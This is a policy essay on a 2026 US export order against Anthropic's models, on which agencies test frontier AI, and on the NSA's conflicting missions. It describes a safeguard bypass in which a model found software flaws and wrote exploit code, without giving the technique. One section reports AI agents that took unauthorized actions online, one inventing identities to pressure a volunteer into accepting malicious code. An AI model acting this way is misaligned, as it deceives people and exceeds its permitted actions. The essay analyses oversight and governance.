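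### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls are rules about sending goods, software or technical information to other countries. Normally a company that wants to export a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and is called a "deemed export".

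An "is-informed" letter is much quicker. BIS writes privately to one company to say that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. BIS does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first, as Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A company that exports without the licence breaks the law, although the letter is not formally a ban.

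BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concerned particular customers and often came before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic went much further, requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

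He also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that BIS already had that power.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

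Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relayed a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

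Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then got Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from identifying. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about every leading company's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

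The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency agreed that users could get around the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). That account is second-hand and does not describe the NSA's tests.

Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of Friday 12 June. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Axios reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later that day on President Trump's instructions. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

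Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so the only safe way to obey the order was to cut off everyone. When Amodei called back to raise this, Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### From shutdown to release

Talks began at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Anthropic sent a co-founder, Tom Brown, who could discuss the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists. Researchers from CAISI and staff from the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Treasury and the NSA also took part. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, according to a US official, so its engineers made more.

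On 26 June Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed restricted until 30 June and returned to the public the next day, after several agency heads had approved the changes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that a new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

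These separate releases suggest that officials had been dealing with two problems. Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards, so it does not easily explain why Lutnick's order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to get past and was not open to the public. The earlier argument over Anthropic's list of organizations explains this better, and the letter of 26 June addressed that argument by giving Lutnick control of the list.

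### What the bypass showed

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos set. Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

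Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including at least eight from three developers, could write the same demonstration code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her argument that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. They had used software with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it, and getting the test scripts took several manual steps. She thought that blocking such requests would make any model worse at repairing software. Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate international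 export controls on hacking software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that officials called her a "radical Democrat", but that does not rebut her argument.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" (SC Media), which asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized it. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that some rival models had no filter to stop them from doing what Amazon had got Fable to do. However, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the signatures are weak evidence about its contents. The letter is better evidence that network defenders expected the shutdown to hurt them.

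Anthropic and these experts judged the bypass by what it let a user do. Officials seem to have worried more about the abilities the safeguards blocked, since Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than almost any human specialist, and if one bypass worked, a more dangerous one might too.

That worry is reasonable, but the bypass was weak evidence for it. Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find narrow bypasses, and it suspected that every developer's models had them. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would find a narrow bypass in 95 per cent of well-protected models and in all badly protected ones. Finding one would then multiply the odds that a model is badly protected by only about 1.05 (1/0.95). A universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be much stronger evidence, but no one had reported one for Fable.

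Officials could still have had good reason to act on weak evidence if missing a real threat would be disastrous. Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that one official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. But this reason applied just as well on 9 June, when the government apparently let the release go ahead. The false alarm also harmed security, because defenders lost a tool for finding flaws.

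Nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic later proposed scoring four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attack then needs
- how easily people can find or obtain the technique

Anthropic wrote this scale after the dispute, and its own case scores well on the first two items. Even so, a shared scale would have let the two sides argue about scores instead of whether Amodei was taking the matter seriously.

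### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, gave the fullest official account at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. He said that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law did not require one. He explained that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy.

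He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had warned the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks of making the model widely available. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he replied that this was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already questioned whether Commerce could skip the review. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they cited a law that requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler's answer fits the power to inform a company that it needs a licence, but fits less well with the power over emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also invoked. An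 Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's legal authority.

Kessler's account of who assessed the risk is also incomplete. According to press accounts, the NSA, which Kessler did not name, helped check the bypass. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, so it may well have had an assessment ready before Jassy called. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's opinion was an odd basis for an emergency order. Its staff may have thought the safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model, which would explain why they rejected Anthropic's first changes.

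### An available procedure

The procedures available to the government explain the form of its response well. The testing scheme in the 2 June executive order was voluntary, its details were not due until August, and CAISI had no binding powers, whereas an export order could stop Anthropic the same day. Just Security wrote that, without wider AI rules, Commerce might have no option except to send private letters to individual companies.

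It also explains why the order fitted the problem so badly. Someone designing a remedy for a weak safeguard would probably not start with users' nationality. Rozenshtein pointed out that, by covering Anthropic's foreign employees, Lutnick's letter risked locking out some of the engineers needed to repair the safeguard.

But the procedure may have suited the danger better than this suggests. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If that was their concern, export controls would have been a fairly sensible choice, because they exist to deal with foreign access. The report relied on one unnamed source, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

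Other facts count against a simple version of the organizational process model, in which the first agency to handle the evidence applies its own routine. Treasury heard Jassy's warning first, but Commerce acted. Bessent's April meeting with the banks was part of Treasury's usual work, but another such meeting could not have removed a model from the market. The problem moved to Commerce, which had the power to do that.

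The order also departed from what BIS staff had done before. Commerce had taken a hands-off approach to American models and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the previous administration's export rule on AI. Someone who knew the bureau's habits could have predicted a letter about chips bound for China, but probably not one that shut down an American product for Americans. Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that the administration decided on the result and then stretched a procedure to get it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the wider problem as using rules for controlling things to govern access to a capability.

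Routine most clearly influenced how quickly officials could act. They had a procedure for imposing a licence requirement, and used it within about a day of Jassy's call. They had no procedure for deciding when a safeguard was good enough, so lifting the requirement took almost three weeks. Stamos compared this with grounding an airliner. Boeing knows which rule its plane has broken and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

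### Bargaining among officials

Bargaining better explains who became involved. Bessent had no formal role in export controls, but he had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. He told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The NSA also had no formal power to stop Fable, but it reportedly argued for export controls beforehand and then helped decide which repairs were acceptable. Lutnick signed the order alone, but several agency heads had to approve lifting it.

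The choice of an is-informed letter also affected whose advice counted, because a licence application would have given the State Department a formal part in the decision. Schub found that in Cold War crises, diplomats talked more than other advisers about politics, including how foreign governments would react. In this case, politicians in France and Britain, both American allies, used the shutdown to argue that their countries depended too much on American AI. State Department officials might have warned of this, but no public account shows whether anyone consulted them or what they would have advised.

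But there is little direct evidence of bargaining before the order. None of the press accounts names an official who opposed it or describes a compromise between agencies. CAISI and the NSA, which might have competed over the testing, both rejected Anthropic's first changes. Any opponents may have kept quiet, or had no time to organize because the decision took about a day. The partial release on 26 June looks more like a compromise, but one between the government and Anthropic.

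### The president and hostility to Anthropic

There is good evidence that Trump was involved in the decision, but accounts differ on how. In Axios' later account, he directed Lutnick to call Amodei. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that other officials made the decision and Trump signed off soon after. Either way, his backing helps to explain the speed, and why a department that had opposed heavy regulation of AI took such a drastic step. This supports Krasner's argument that presidents can overrule the bureaucracy when they care enough. Trump's backing does not explain why the department used a rule about foreigners, because a president who simply wanted the models offline had no particular reason to prefer one.

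The role of hostility to Anthropic is harder to judge. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Other developers whose models could do the same tasks received no such letter. Stamos suggested that officials either panicked about something they did not fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a disfavoured company.

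Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute and said officials had issued it reluctantly. Some of what they did fits his account. They left Anthropic's older models on sale and let Fable return in under three weeks. A government that wanted to harm the company could have done much more, though even a short shutdown would have served as a warning.

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it was on better terms with the White House. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting during the dispute. Yet the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Hostility to Anthropic therefore cannot explain all of the administration's caution about new models.

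It could still explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request. But the cases also differed in timing and cooperation. OpenAI agreed to limits before a general release, while Anthropic's model was already in public use and the company reportedly refused to withdraw it. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Officials could now get similar results by asking because they had already stretched an old procedure once.

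## Turf and the placement of AI evaluation institutes

When Commerce stopped Anthropic's models in June, federal officials had spent more than a month arguing about who should test such models. They were arguing about turf, the tasks and decisions an agency claims as its own. The outcome mattered for evaluation institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, because an institute's parent agency can influence what it tests and who reads the results.

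### Autonomy and budgets

In his chapter on turf in *Bureaucracy*, Wilson argued that agency heads often value autonomy, or undisputed control over their own task, more than a larger budget. An agency with rivals has to negotiate over its decisions and may lose the credit for its successes. He advised agency heads to look for tasks that no one else performs, fight organizations that try to take theirs, turn down work far from their mission, and be wary of joint projects.

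AI testing is a useful case for his claim because it involved so little money. CAISI had at most $15 million a year, in a department that spends billions, so an official who only wanted a bigger budget would have had little reason to want it. Some officials may have expected the money to grow, but influence over which models reach the market seems a more likely motive.

### The contest over testing

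In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met with technology companies and trade groups about Mythos. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In May, The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that the office had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

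National security officials argued that a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws was a matter for intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access. But he also wanted Commerce to have a role, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

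Commerce officials predicted that, with the proposed centre, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see the tests as a weapon. A third group, pro-industry aides, thought any regulation could slow American companies down. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in The Washington Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that one person described the dispute as a "knife fight".

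CAISI lost an early turf contest in May, when it had to delete its notice of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold reported that the White House told the institute the notice would conflict with a planned executive order. The Next Web reported that CAISI's staff never heard a reason. Both accounts could be true if only CAISI's managers knew the reason. CAISI kept testing models but lost its public claim to the task.

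Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". David Sacks had reportedly led the opposition. Sacks dropped his objections when the period for government access shrank from 90 days to 30, which he called a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

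A simple theory of turf does not fully explain the proposal by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, because another official would run the centre. He may have believed that intelligence agencies would do the job better than Commerce, or expected to have more influence over them.

### Who does what under the June order

Neither side got what it wanted when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to design classified tests and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The table shows each body's role.

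| Body | Designing the tests and framework | Designating a covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead | Its Director decides |
| CISA | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | Not named |
| Rest of the Pentagon | Not named | Consulted "as appropriate" |
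| Director of National Intelligence | Not named | Not named |

The order left out the proposed intelligence centre, though Trump made the Director of National Intelligence head of his new Super Intelligence Force in October. Commerce kept a role in designing the tests but got no formal say in which models are covered. The order does not mention CAISI.

The executive order's final text has the Commerce Secretary act "through" the Director of NIST, wording that was missing from an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under this wording, Commerce's advice comes only from NIST, its standards body, and not from BIS, its export bureau. But ten days later BIS shut down Anthropic's models without using the new process. The order did not prevent this, because its clause ruling out compulsory licences covers only what section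 3 authorizes, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law.

Participation is voluntary, but a developer cannot refuse to have its model designated, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. The NSA could test a model after its release without the developer's help, and the developer might never see the result, because the government shares assessments only "as appropriate". The designation carries no penalty, though officials could cite it when they use other powers.

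The order is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so public release may come considerably later.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised the problem of testers needing more than 30 days or disagreeing with the company about a repair. Under the order, the company can apparently go ahead in either case. The article also cast doubt on all three lead agencies. CISA was short of staff and had no Senate-confirmed head. Treasury knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead on AI in general. The NSA had avoided steep cuts, but a political purge of its leaders in 2025 could make it harder for it to coordinate the work. The NSA still seems the most likely of the three to dominate, whatever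 the formal arrangement.

### The framework since August

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

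Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that it was also unclear whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments.

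There is good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but that does not justify hiding the rest. The order classifies the tests but not the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality and the choice of partners. Secrecy also favours developers that have already read the rules, because they can plan releases around them while newcomers have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups on both left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

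The White House also told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Cairncross promoted American open-source AI at a security conference the same day. The exclusion helps that campaign, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, while Anthropic could take Fable offline in an evening.

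It is unclear how many models the government has reviewed under the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but, according to DiMolfetta, did not disclose whether any company had supplied an unreleased one. VandeHei's December account of models that the administration rejected or pulled back suggests reviews were taking place by then, but they may not have followed the framework.

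The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Its main evidence is the export order against Anthropic and the limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials cleared for a wider launch in July. Both happened before the framework was finished, so they are good evidence that companies fear the government's other powers but weaker evidence of how the framework operates. A better test would be whether a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway suffered any consequences.

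### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created CAISSI as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from the name but left the institute inside NIST. A presentation by NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. After the institute was renamed again in autumn 2026, NIST kept the same sentence but changed "AI" to "SI". This second renaming seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary, unlike the first, which came with a new emphasis.

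The changes of director probably did more harm. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed the removal of Collin Burns in April partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. After Chris Fall resigned in July, Axios reported that Arvind Raman would act as director while continuing to run NIST. CAISI therefore had new or temporary leaders while other agencies were dividing up its work. Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Lutnick asking about the lack of a permanent director.

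Published figures for CAISI's budget differ but are mostly compatible. ABC News reported $10 million a year, and Gold put it at less than $15 million. According to Transformer, Congress appropriated $10 million, and CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That makes about $15 million this year, including $5 million from the loan.

Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. ABC News put CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies $80 million for Britain. Transformer put the British budget at "almost six times" CAISSI's, which gives just under $90 million if CAISSI's is $15 million. Both comparisons therefore imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The published staff figures agree much better.

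CAISI has only about 30 people, so it borrows expertise from other agencies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS, a rapid-response testing group that CAISI oversees, which draws on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. This arrangement makes placement matter less, since an institute in Commerce can still use the NSA's hackers and the Energy Department's weapons scientists. It also makes CAISI dependent on agencies that may want to take over its work.

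Congress has moved slowly. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The bill's supporters could not go higher because of a House rule on spending limits. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million but has not been introduced.

### The halt on public reports

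A week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they put the order into effect. The officials included Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal. Some officials thought the order had assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

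Gold reported that CAISI also had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies. The ban on meetings must have had exceptions, because CAISI's researchers joined the talks with Anthropic on 15 June.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August about the missing reports, and that OpenAI had called for more money and support for the institute.

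In November ABC News reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". The halt seems narrower than reported, because CAISSI helped to publish the October guidance on handling incidents, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what someone could already do. NIST's site also carries an item on GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August.

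The halt probably covers test results for American models, but not testing methods and perhaps not results for Chinese models. If so, the public can find out how the government measures a dangerous ability, but not which American models have it.

Officials may have had a legitimate reason for this. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, criminals learn which model to use. Publishing scores could also reveal where the classified threshold lies. But CAISI could have held back those details and still published its main conclusions.

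The halt also shows that bodies other than an institute's parent agency can stop it from publishing. Commerce had opposed moving the tests to the intelligence agencies, and its own institute, CAISI, had to stop publishing on instructions from the White House. Moving CAISI to another executive department would not have protected its reports either.

White House influence may have grown since then. In November, ABC News, citing two former officials, described informal reporting to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement as the October plan for three CAISSI officials to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

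Because the arrangement is informal, Commerce remains legally responsible for CAISSI, so Congress would normally question Lutnick or Raman about a missing report. But if Cairncross made the decision, they might be unable to explain it.

### Which risks the institute tests

A standards body tends to produce methods that other people can use. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached 67 per cent. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

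Officials looking only for cyber capabilities would miss this result. Under the June order, the result could not make a model "covered", however bad the score.

Commerce's mission has probably influenced the tests too. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro combined nine public benchmarks in subjects including coding, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Apart from cybersecurity, these mostly measure how good a product is and reveal less about whether it is dangerous. That emphasis suits a department concerned with American competitiveness.

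DiMolfetta cited a New York Times report that the NSA was testing Mythos on the defences of American military networks and studying how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Testers with that assignment will learn a lot about a model's ability to attack well-defended systems, but probably not much about whether it helps an amateur with dangerous chemistry.

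### Whom companies trust

Commerce's prediction that companies would avoid an intelligence agency has not come true so far. Kosiba described many conversations with leading developers, and later in the year companies took their findings about encryption to the NSA. But they had seen what happened to Anthropic in June, so they may be cooperating out of fear.

Companies that fear officials could give them different evidence than companies that trust them. A frightened company will hand over a model when officials ask for it, but it has less reason to mention a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed, because the report might bring another export order. An institute that depends on voluntary disclosure needs companies to believe that bad news will not automatically lead to punishment.

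According to Gold, much of the industry would prefer to deal with CAISI because it has the expertise and existing agreements. Some officials also thought that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. For example, if an NSA tester uses a classified technique to get past a model's safeguards, the engineers who need to fix them may not have clearance to learn how the technique works.

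The prediction about other countries is harder to check. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it cannot block a model and has changed its name, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in 2025. Transformer nevertheless judged it more influential than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

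Transformer also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI had tested Fable and may have reported problems privately, and the documents came out when the White House was limiting what CAISI could publish.

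On 4 August, the British institute disclosed that AI agents using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. It catalogued 19 cases. In the worst, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

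That disclosure was awkward for the institute, whose own tests had gone wrong, and for the two companies. CAISI was under orders not to publish anything similar about American models. The British institute's parent ministry also promotes the AI industry, so a parent agency with an economic mission does not necessarily suppress bad results. Publishing may be politically easier in Britain because most leading models come from American companies. But this also makes the institute vulnerable, because British testers could lose early access to the models that matter most if the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

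The EU AI Office works differently because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The test for which models face the Act's strictest rules is public. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model does not belong in the category. In the United States, the threshold is secret, and a developer has no formal right to contest its model's designation.

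However, computing power is a crude measure of danger. A small, efficient model could be good at hacking yet fall below a computing-power threshold, while a larger, fairly harmless model exceeds it. The NSA's tests should be better at identifying the small model because they measure hacking ability directly, but outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies its own threshold consistently.

Testers inside a regulator get access without relying on companies' goodwill. The strongest objection is that companies may become guarded. A company that expects a fine will have lawyers review whatever it hands over, and its engineers may avoid writing down half-formed worries that the Commission could later demand.

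### Where to put an institute

The best argument for placing an AI evaluation institute in a commerce department or standards body is that companies can bring it problems at little risk. NIST cannot fine them or ban their products, and it can publish methods that outside researchers check and improve. The main objection is that NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose central purpose is economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments for that reason. If the institute found an American model too dangerous to sell, it would have to persuade a secretary whose job is to promote American business.

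The June order is only partial evidence against this. It shows that Commerce can take a profitable product off the market, but the president supported the decision and CAISI had little part in it. The Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, so the conflict would remain.

An intelligence agency knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge whether a model would add to their abilities. Its staff can also run tests that require access to secrets. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only a government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

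The objection is that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the June order for letting the NSA Director both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposed using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But several work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

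A science ministry does not spy, and its main task is not promoting exports. It may find it easier to recruit researchers who would not join an intelligence agency. The United States has no exact equivalent, but the Energy Department, which has weapons laboratories and supercomputing agreements with AI companies, is probably the closest. But a science ministry usually cannot make another department act, so the British institute's influence depends heavily on personal connections. Leung's advice reaches the prime minister because Leung holds two jobs, and a new prime minister could choose a different adviser.

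**An independent body** would be harder for a president or a department to silence. The Brennan Center pointed out that Congress could create and fund one with power to test models and possibly to license them. Another version, in the Great American AI Act, would have the government license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

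An institute outside the departments may hear about classified threats late and be left out of the meetings where officials choose a response. A law may also fail to protect its independence. In 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a law allowed presidents to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

Congress could also leave CAISSI where it is and require it to publish a summary of every test within a fixed time, with the dangerous details removed. Companies might then hand over fewer models, since participation is voluntary and a bad result would become public. But the requirement would directly address what happened in June, because officials who wanted to stop the reports would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

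## Agencies with two missions: the NSA and AI research on encryption

An evaluation institute inside the NSA would belong to an agency with two conflicting missions. Some NSA staff break into foreign networks and can use unknown security flaws to do so. Others protect American military and classified systems and want the same flaws fixed. The agency often has to choose between these goals, because Americans and foreigners use much of the same software and encryption, and a flaw usually loses its value for spying once it is fixed.

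In 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance recommended making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, then created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. One director still heads both offense and defense, so the conflict between the two missions remains.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government decides whether to disclose a flaw mainly through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests that agencies have in a decision. Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that the White House published the process's charter in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked NSA hacking tools. North Korean hackers had used one of those tools that May in the WannaCry attack, which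 disrupted British hospitals.

Under the charter, the process has four steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. A review board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council.
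4. If the board chooses disclosure, officials tell the maker, within seven working days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

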